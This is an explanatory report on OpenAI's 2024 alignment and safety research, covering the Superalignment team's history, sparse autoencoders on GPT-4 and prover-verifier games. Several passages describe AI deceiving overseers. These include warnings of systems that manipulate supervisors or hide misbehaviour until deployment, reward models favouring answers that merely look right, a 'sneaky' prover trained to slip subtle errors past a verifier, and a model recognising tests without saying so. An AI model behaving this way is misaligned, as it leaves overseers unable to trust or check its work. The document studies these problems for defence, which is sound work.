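# OpenAI's published alignment and safety research in 2024

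## The Superalignment team, its grants and the other teams that published

OpenAI published about ten papers on alignment and safety in 2024. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Safety includes alignment, but also covers preventing people from using a well-behaved system to do harm. Some papers came from the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people until OpenAI dissolved it in May. Others came from staff who worked on the models OpenAI was already selling.

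### How a chatbot is trained, and where human rating fails

A chatbot starts out as a network that developers pretrain on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The resulting network can continue a physics lecture or a recipe, but it makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

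In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the network to imitate those answers. This mostly settles format and tone. It is expensive because someone has to write every example, and people usually find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that. Human raters compare answers that the model wrote to the same prompt, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers adjust the reward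 model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts far from its fine-tuned starting point, because training on the score alone tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

All of this depends on the raters, because the reward model learns which answers they picked and has no other information about which answers are correct. If raters miss a bug in a program, the buggy version scores as well as a sound one, and if it looks tidier it scores better. Training then favors whatever looks right to the rater. This hardly matters for a short email. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the announcement of a funding program described below, gives an example where it matters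 a lot, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and nobody can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, warned the US Senate of systems that find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, or that hide misbehavior until after deployment (Saunders, 2024).

### The team's founding terms

OpenAI set up the team on July 5, 2023 to work on this problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company named Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike said that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that this meant mid-2027. OpenAI also appeared to promise the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date."

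The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it at large scale on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. That first system would also need aligning, so OpenAI listed three things the team had to develop: a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, ways to check the trained model by automatically searching for bad behavior and for suspicious activity inside it, and a test of the whole pipeline in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.

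Scalable oversight, one half of the training method, uses AI systems to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems. It works only if checking a specific complaint takes less skill than finding the fault unaided. A reviewer who could never find the one dangerous line in a long program, for example, may still be able to confirm that it is dangerous once a second model has pointed to it. But the second model can also raise false alarms or overlook the same faults as the human. OpenAI's main test of the idea in 2024 was CriticGPT, a model it trained to find bugs in code.

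The other half concerned tasks that people cannot supervise even with help. The team hoped that a strong model would generalize correctly from weaker supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns 2023) previewed the team's first paper on this in December 2023. The researchers had a small model label data, then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model usually outperformed the small one, but the gains were small when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Reward models perform that task in RLHF, so the result was encouraging for the general idea but much less so for RLHF.

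### Grants to outside researchers

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI opened the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, split evenly between a stipend and funding for compute and research. OpenAI did not require experience in alignment, and wrote that it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on it for the first time. Applications were due by February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of that date.

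The research directions followed the team's own agenda closely. Weak-to-strong generalization came first, followed by interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model, with an "AI lie detector" as one suggested use) and scalable oversight. A looser list included honesty, robustness against deliberate attack, new evaluations, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Burns had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in his December talk, but according to a later note to the transcript, OpenAI canceled the prizes and moved the money into the grants.

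In its answers to applicants, OpenAI asked little of grantees beyond a brief email every quarter and public results when the grant ended. It offered them a shared Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours. It hoped to pay the fellowships' compute money directly to the students so that their universities would not decide how to spend it.

The program's output is hard to establish. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients or the number of applications. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" for a single author, RS, alongside support from Stanford Data Science. The paper has many authors and funders, and the credit shows only that the grant supported that one author. Grantees had to make their results public, so more work must exist if the program ran as planned, but outsiders can't identify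 all of it without a list of recipients.

OpenAI later took a different approach to outside funding. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had created the previous summer. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money adds to an existing pool and gives the company no influence over which projects are chosen. The institute had already vetted the proposals. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million of a total above £27 million, and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. It reports 60 projects in eight countries in the first round, and the institute announced the recipients.

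OpenAI also wanted different things from outsiders in the two programs. In 2023 it was recruiting people to its own research agenda, but by 2026 it wanted them to do work it was not doing itself. It described work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute as the labs' job, and hoped that independent researchers would pursue theoretical ideas that might still matter if today's methods stop working. The fund's subjects include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. OpenAI also kept a program of its own, a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, to run from September to the following February.

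### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in the middle of May 2024. On May 17, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was at times short of compute for its research. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the company reassigned the roughly 25 people still on the team to other work.

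Kahn, an editor at Fortune, had spoken to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever stopped working at the company after that, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. One source said instead that the shortage went back to the beginning.

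These sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing equity under the exit agreements OpenAI then used, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But named sources also support the core of the story. Leike had publicly complained about compute, and in September Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had quit after struggling to get the resources the work required.

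OpenAI's first reply, from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and didn't address the 20% promise. They described an approach built on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop," which Kahn read as a shift toward testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. That summer, in a letter from Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the promise. They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so, or else what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years. On August 1, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company." Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

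OpenAI's 20% compute promise was looser than most people remembered. The opening lines of the announcement mention the new team and the 20% together, so a reader would naturally assume the compute was for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment," called the team its "chief basic research bet," and said it expected many other teams to contribute. It also spread the compute over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether this meant equal amounts each year or small amounts followed by a large one at the end. Under the literal wording, the promise still had three years to run when the team closed.

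However, Altman's version is broader than that wording allows. OpenAI had written in July 2023 that the new effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If product safety counts toward the 20%, the company could meet the target partly with work it was going to do anyway. So OpenAI probably did not break the literal terms of the promise in May 2024, but it redefined the promise afterward. It had also left the team it announced alongside the promise without the means to do its more ambitious work.

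### The year's papers and who wrote them

The team's research kept appearing after the team was gone. The table gives the main alignment and safety papers that OpenAI released in 2024. Two of its entries get only a line each here:

- In the January study of biological threats, OpenAI gave 100 people planning tasks, half of them with access to GPT-4, and found a slight gain in accuracy that was too small to be statistically significant.
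- The November papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults, cover how OpenAI works with outside testers and how it trains a model to invent varied attacks.

The papers credit individual authors, so the team in the last column is in most cases an inference from where those people worked.

| Date in 2024 | Subject | Team, and leaders among the authors |
|---|---|---|
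| January 31 | Whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats | Preparedness, which assesses severe risks from new models |
| April 19 | Instruction hierarchy: whom a model should obey when instructions conflict | Safety Systems, which works on deployed models |
| June 6 | Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts in GPT-4's internal activity | Superalignment; Sutskever and Leike |
| June 27 | CriticGPT: a model that finds bugs in code | Superalignment; Leike |
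| July 17 | Prover-verifier games: making solutions easier to check | Superalignment; Leike |
| July 24 | Rule-based rewards: scoring answers against written rules | Safety Systems |
| November 21 | Red teaming (two papers) | Policy research and Safety Systems |
| December 20 | Deliberative alignment: training a model to reason about safety rules | Safety Systems and reasoning researchers |

All three Superalignment papers came out after May 17, and Leike is an author of each. The CriticGPT paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), came out six weeks after Leike and Sutskever resigned and thanks them both "for their vision of superalignment."

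A project can start many months before its paper is published. The Superalignment team formed in July 2023 and took five months to release its first paper, even though it began with experienced staff and ideas already in hand. At roughly that pace, work on the papers of June and July 2024 began no later than the winter, when Leike was still running the team. Studies with human judges probably take longer, because researchers have to recruit the judges and collect their work before starting the analysis.

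Because of the same delay, if OpenAI dropped a line of research after the breakup in May, the gap would hardly show in its publications before the end of the year. Departures are a quicker signal, and Fortune (2024) reported that by late August the researchers who had left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yuri Burda, who co-wrote the prover-verifier paper; Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper; and Collin Burns, who had presented the weak-to-strong work. Fortune also listed John Schulman, the cofounder who had apparently been due to take over Superalignment's work in May.

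## Measuring features inside GPT-4 with sparse autoencoders

A human rater sees only what a model writes. Reading the activity inside the model would give researchers evidence that does not depend on a rater noticing a fault. The Superalignment team's interpretability group worked on this and published its results on June 6, 2024, three weeks after OpenAI dissolved the team. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) split GPT-4's activity at one layer into 16 million units, hoping that each would match a concept a person could recognize.

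### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers contain many thousands of neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Researchers can study a neuron by collecting the inputs that make it fire strongly and looking for a common pattern, but often there is no obvious one. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

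The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Because each neuron takes part in many patterns, it is hard to infer from a single neuron which concept is active.

*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, says that neurons are active on nearly every input, but only a small fraction of all concepts matters in any one passage. To make use of this difference, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's dense activity with a few active units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. They hope that each latent represents one feature, meaning one concept that the model uses.

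### The encoder, the decoder and the TopK rule

Gao and colleagues took their data from GPT-4's residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. They recorded it five sixths of the way through the model, late enough to contain many features but before the model specializes in picking the next token. They also ran many experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that needs less compute.

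Call the recorded list $x$, and suppose it has $d$ numbers. The older kind of autoencoder turns it into $n$ latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and multiplying by it measures how strongly $x$ matches each row's pattern. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's value.

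Something has to keep the list of active latents short. The older method does it with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' values to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

However, the penalty also falls when a latent that should be active takes a smaller value. This effect, called shrinkage, distorts every active latent. For a single latent with correct value $a$ and a decoder column of length one, the loss at value $z$ is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a latent that should have the value 1 settles at 0.9.

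Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and used a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and the researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. To check for shrinkage, they froze the choice of active latents in trained autoencoders and searched for values that gave better reconstructions. These values were higher on average in the ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but not in the TopK ones. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so TopK probably also picks better latents. One drawback is that TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however simple or complicated the passage is.

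### Dead latents

In large autoencoders, many latents stop activating during training and never recover. A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so the training algorithm gets no signal about how to change it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in an autoencoder with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small. Anthropic had run into the same problem in work published in May 2024, when it looked for features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in its largest autoencoder were alive.

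Two remedies for dead latents mattered most. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training can then change the two matrices separately. The researchers also added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. At each step they computed the error left by the live latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and used the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512) to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. They then added $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This increases computation by only about 10%.

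The researchers trained the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, and with both remedies, 7% of its latents were dead. More than 15 million were alive, which is more than in an Anthropic autoencoder twice the size. This is a gain in efficiency, but the labs studied different models, and a live latent can still be meaningless.

### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4's activity and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error:

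$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

They normalized the error so that 1 is the score for always guessing the average activity, and 0 is a perfect reconstruction.

At $k = 32$ ($\ln k \approx 3.47$), the formula simplifies to roughly $1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$. Each doubling of the number of latents, $n$, cuts the first term by about 11% and leaves the 0.199 unchanged.

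| Latents | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{17}$ (131,072) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| $2^{30}$ (about 1 billion) | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| $2^{40}$ (about 1 trillion) | 0.016 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

Everything below the top row is extrapolation. The researchers did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder until its error stopped falling, so they left it out of the fit, and its real error was presumably somewhat above 0.30. The bottom two rows go far beyond anything they trained, but are included because OpenAI wrote that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents. If the formula held that far, a trillion latents would still leave about a fifth of the activity unexplained at this sparsity. Allowing more active latents helps only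 a little, since the irreducible part is still about 0.18 at $k = 128$.

The irreducible error surprised the researchers, since a big enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggested that some of the activity might be unstructured noise or have a kind of structure that the method handles badly. Losing noise wouldn't matter, but if the activity has structure, the autoencoder may be leaving out things that matter, and adding latents won't recover them. They also found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

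### Four measures of quality

Low reconstruction error is not enough to make an autoencoder useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reach zero error by giving every possible state its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. They therefore used four other measures, two of them only on GPT-2 small.

*Downstream loss*, which researchers measured on both models, is how much worse a language model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activity. With the 16-million-latent reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier papers used.

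The two figures differ because they use different baselines. The older measure is based on the damage done by setting all the activity at that layer to zero. The score is the share of that damage the reconstruction avoids. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If, to use invented numbers, the intact model had a loss of 2.0 and the zeroed model 12.0, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18 with the reconstruction. The extra 0.18 is small next to 10, but language models improve so slowly with compute that a developer might need about ten times as much compute to undo the increase. The 10% figure is less misleading because it compares the reconstruction with a working model.

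*Probe loss* tests whether the autoencoder found features that researchers expected. OpenAI's researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they trained a very simple classifier on each latent separately and kept the best result. Latents did better than the raw residual stream values on both models, and the GPT-4 autoencoders improved during training without being trained on these tasks. The measure takes little compute, but it covers only concepts that someone thought to include.

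*Explainability* measures whether a simple rule predicts when a latent is active. An earlier OpenAI project's scoring method gave a high mark to "stop" as the explanation for a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop," even though "stop" is far too broad. To catch errors like this, Gao and colleagues used an automatic method that finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates a latent, then tests which of those tokens it can replace with a wildcard. They scored the resulting rules for false alarms as well as misses. Latents were generally easiest to explain in autoencoders with many latents and a small $k$. The method captures only simple token patterns, and they ran it only on GPT-2 small.

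*Ablation sparsity*, also measured only on GPT-2 small, is how narrowly the effects spread when researchers switch off one latent. They recorded the change in the model's score for every possible token at 16 positions and calculated the share of those scores that were effectively affected. The share was 10–14% for switching off a latent, compared with 60% for switching off one raw number in the residual stream. A larger $k$ improved this measure but made latents harder to explain, so no single setting was best on all four measures.

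There is no systematic measurement of whether the latents in GPT-4 have clear meanings. The evidence is a public viewer and a set of examples, such as a latent for phrases about things (especially people) being flawed, and others that respond to the same concept in several languages. The researchers wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at did not yet have a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4.

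### What the measurements imply for safety

Some of this work bears on safety. In GPT-2 small, the researchers quickly found a latent for profanity, and the model produced much less profanity when they forced that latent to negative values. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation that the latent affects the model's behavior. OpenAI hoped features would soon help it monitor and steer its models, and planned to test this on its frontier models.

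The study could not have shown that GPT-4 was safe. An active latent for deception would be a reason to investigate, but an inactive one would prove very little, because the relevant activity could be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in a latent nobody can interpret, or at another layer. The researchers also gave the model only 64 tokens at a time, perhaps fifty words, which they acknowledged may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior. Also, examining one layer shows what information is present there, but not how the model computed it or what it does with it afterward.

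None of the four measures compares the autoencoder with a tool that needs less compute on a safety task either. Other researchers made that comparison the following year.

### Later tests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Their test set included kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The standard tool, a linear probe, classifies prompts using a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

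They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which also did worse than probes on the original activity. So at least in the Gemma model they studied, some of what the autoencoder discarded was not noise. They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the method useless. Examining latents had helped them find flaws in their own data, for instance. Even there the advantage may be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets.

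In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team looked back on its year of work on autoencoders. It regretted having measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody could say what a lower but still substantial error meant in practice. The same objection applies to OpenAI's scaling law. An error of 0.30 is better than 0.42, but neither number measures whether the autoencoder would catch a dangerous behavior.

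There is also some doubt about whether latents match real features at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ a lot from the activity of a language model, so the 9% isn't a reliable estimate for GPT-4. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This warning is harder to dismiss, because much of the GPT-4 evidence consists of examples that look plausible.

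The best case for the method comes from OpenAI's later work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the latent most effective at producing this effect was a "toxic persona" latent. In the pretraining data, it responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and among jailbreaks, to those that try to change the character the assistant plays. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back close to normal.

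These results are compatible with Google DeepMind's negative ones. Training a linear probe requires labeled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for, but they did not need to suspect a toxic persona in advance to find one with the autoencoder. Google DeepMind made a similar distinction, calling autoencoders powerful for discovering the unexpected and recommending a purpose-built dataset once the target is clear.

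OpenAI also tried making the model itself easier to interpret. In November 2025 it presented small language models trained with nearly all their weights at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. Cost is the obstacle to doing this at scale. A month later, Google DeepMind saw some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models.

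Anthropic has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the company's interpretability team now favors work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic has kept sparse autoencoders, which its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described in June as a valuable tool, but it has also developed an alternative that uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activity in words and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus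 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. As with sparse autoencoders, training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Most recently, researchers have challenged the premise that single neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that better tools and newer models have weakened that premise. In preliminary audits of one open-weight model, about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative sides were counted separately. Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship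 program, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. If it is correct, researchers could study many models without first training an autoencoder with millions of latents. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

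## Experiments with human judges: prover-verifier games and CriticGPT

Two of the Superalignment team's 2024 papers rely on human judgments rather than measurements of a model's internals. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. The CriticGPT researchers instead gave human reviewers a second model that points out bugs in the output.

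### Right answers that people struggle to check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school math, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways within one answer. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible even when the final answer was correct.

The researchers then paid contractors to mark solutions as correct or incorrect, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors could reliably judge solutions that the model wrote before this training. On solutions it wrote afterward, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

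The human study was careful in most respects. It collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. Nobody worked for more than four hours, and the researchers dropped four people whose results looked like guessing. The time limit on each problem is harder to interpret. It makes easy problems difficult to judge, as a substitute for output that people couldn't judge however long they had. But a writing style that helps hurried readers, who skip steps, may not help readers who study every step and still miss the error because the problem is too hard for them.

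### Training a prover against a small verifier

The researchers defined "easy to check" using two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak but trusted checker can test the claims of a powerful, untrusted party. The prover $\pi$ writes a solution $\pi(x)$ to a problem $x$, and the verifier $v$ gives it a score from 0 to 1.

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, so $v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$.
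- **Soundness:** whenever any prover $\pi'$ of the same kind writes an incorrect solution, the verifier rejects it, so $v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$.

Both conditions are necessary because a verifier could accept every good solution by accepting everything, or avoid ever accepting a bad one by rejecting everything. Neural networks don't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks.

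Each round of training starts with the verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, using the formula that fits a reward model to human preferences, but with known answers in place of human raters. The prover, a single network, then trains against the verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, the reward favors solutions that are correct and convincing to the verifier. In the sneaky role, a prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and the reward favors solutions that are incorrect but convincing.

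Both models start the next round from their original weights. The only difference is that the verifier's training data now includes solutions from the earlier provers, so the new verifier trains on labeled examples of the tricks that fooled the last one.

The reward that worked best starts by centering the verifier's scores. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each one to get $V'$. The reward is then

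$$R = \begin{cases} (2c-1)(2h-1)\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. The table works this out for an invented batch of four solutions.

| Solution | Centered score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 |
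| Incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the third solution, which is correct but unconvincing, gets a lower reward than the second, which is incorrect but convincing. The researchers did this deliberately to prioritize convincingness, even though it breaks a rule in their theory. Under that rule, a solution that fits its role should always get a higher reward than one that doesn't.

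The researchers also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely, with a fixed penalty for every solution that does not fit its role, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by surface features, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style of each role instead of checking the math. With the main reward, the two styles were also distinguishable in early rounds, but by the last round a small classifier could hardly tell them apart.

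### Results and the legibility tax

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers against them, and counted the training steps each prover needed to find a weakness. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round against a verifier with a thousandth.

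The sneaky prover's flaws also became less obvious. In OpenAI's example, a father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75 through arithmetic that was consistent from there on.

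Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the solutions were about as legible as those from before any reinforcement learning, and the model was much more accurate. However, OpenAI puts the gain in accuracy at half of what training only for correct answers achieved. The researchers call this gap the legibility tax.

The size of the verifier mattered. When the verifier had 10,000 times less compute than the prover, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor tuning as the cause, but they suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes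 of a verifier just like itself. Developers of a superhuman model would then have to find a verifier of a suitable size without knowing the right range in advance.

The experiment used one dataset of easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and every training problem needed a known answer. The need for known answers is the more serious limit, because scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers. The researchers hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but did not test this.

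The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot is weak. It comes from a pilot study with 10 contractors, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell. The main study, which produced the results on helpful solutions, randomized the assignment.

### An objection to the theory, and a way around the tax

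Kirchner and colleagues also considered equilibria of their game in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither could gain by changing. They proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold, provided the prover can be any deterministic function.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) argue that the underlying design, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, has important theoretical weaknesses. Equilibria match valid proofs only under restrictions such as determinism. The researchers constructed a case without these restrictions in which a valid protocol exists, but reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Training could therefore reach a stable state and still produce an untrustworthy verifier.

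Their construction does not directly refute the theorem, because it concerns yes-or-no problems, while OpenAI's verifier scores written solutions. It also does not affect the experimental results, and OpenAI's researchers had already acknowledged that language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The more practical point is that a verifier should be able to ask follow-up questions. In complexity theory, one message can prove only claims with a short proof that is easy to check (the class NP). Repeated exchanges can prove a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

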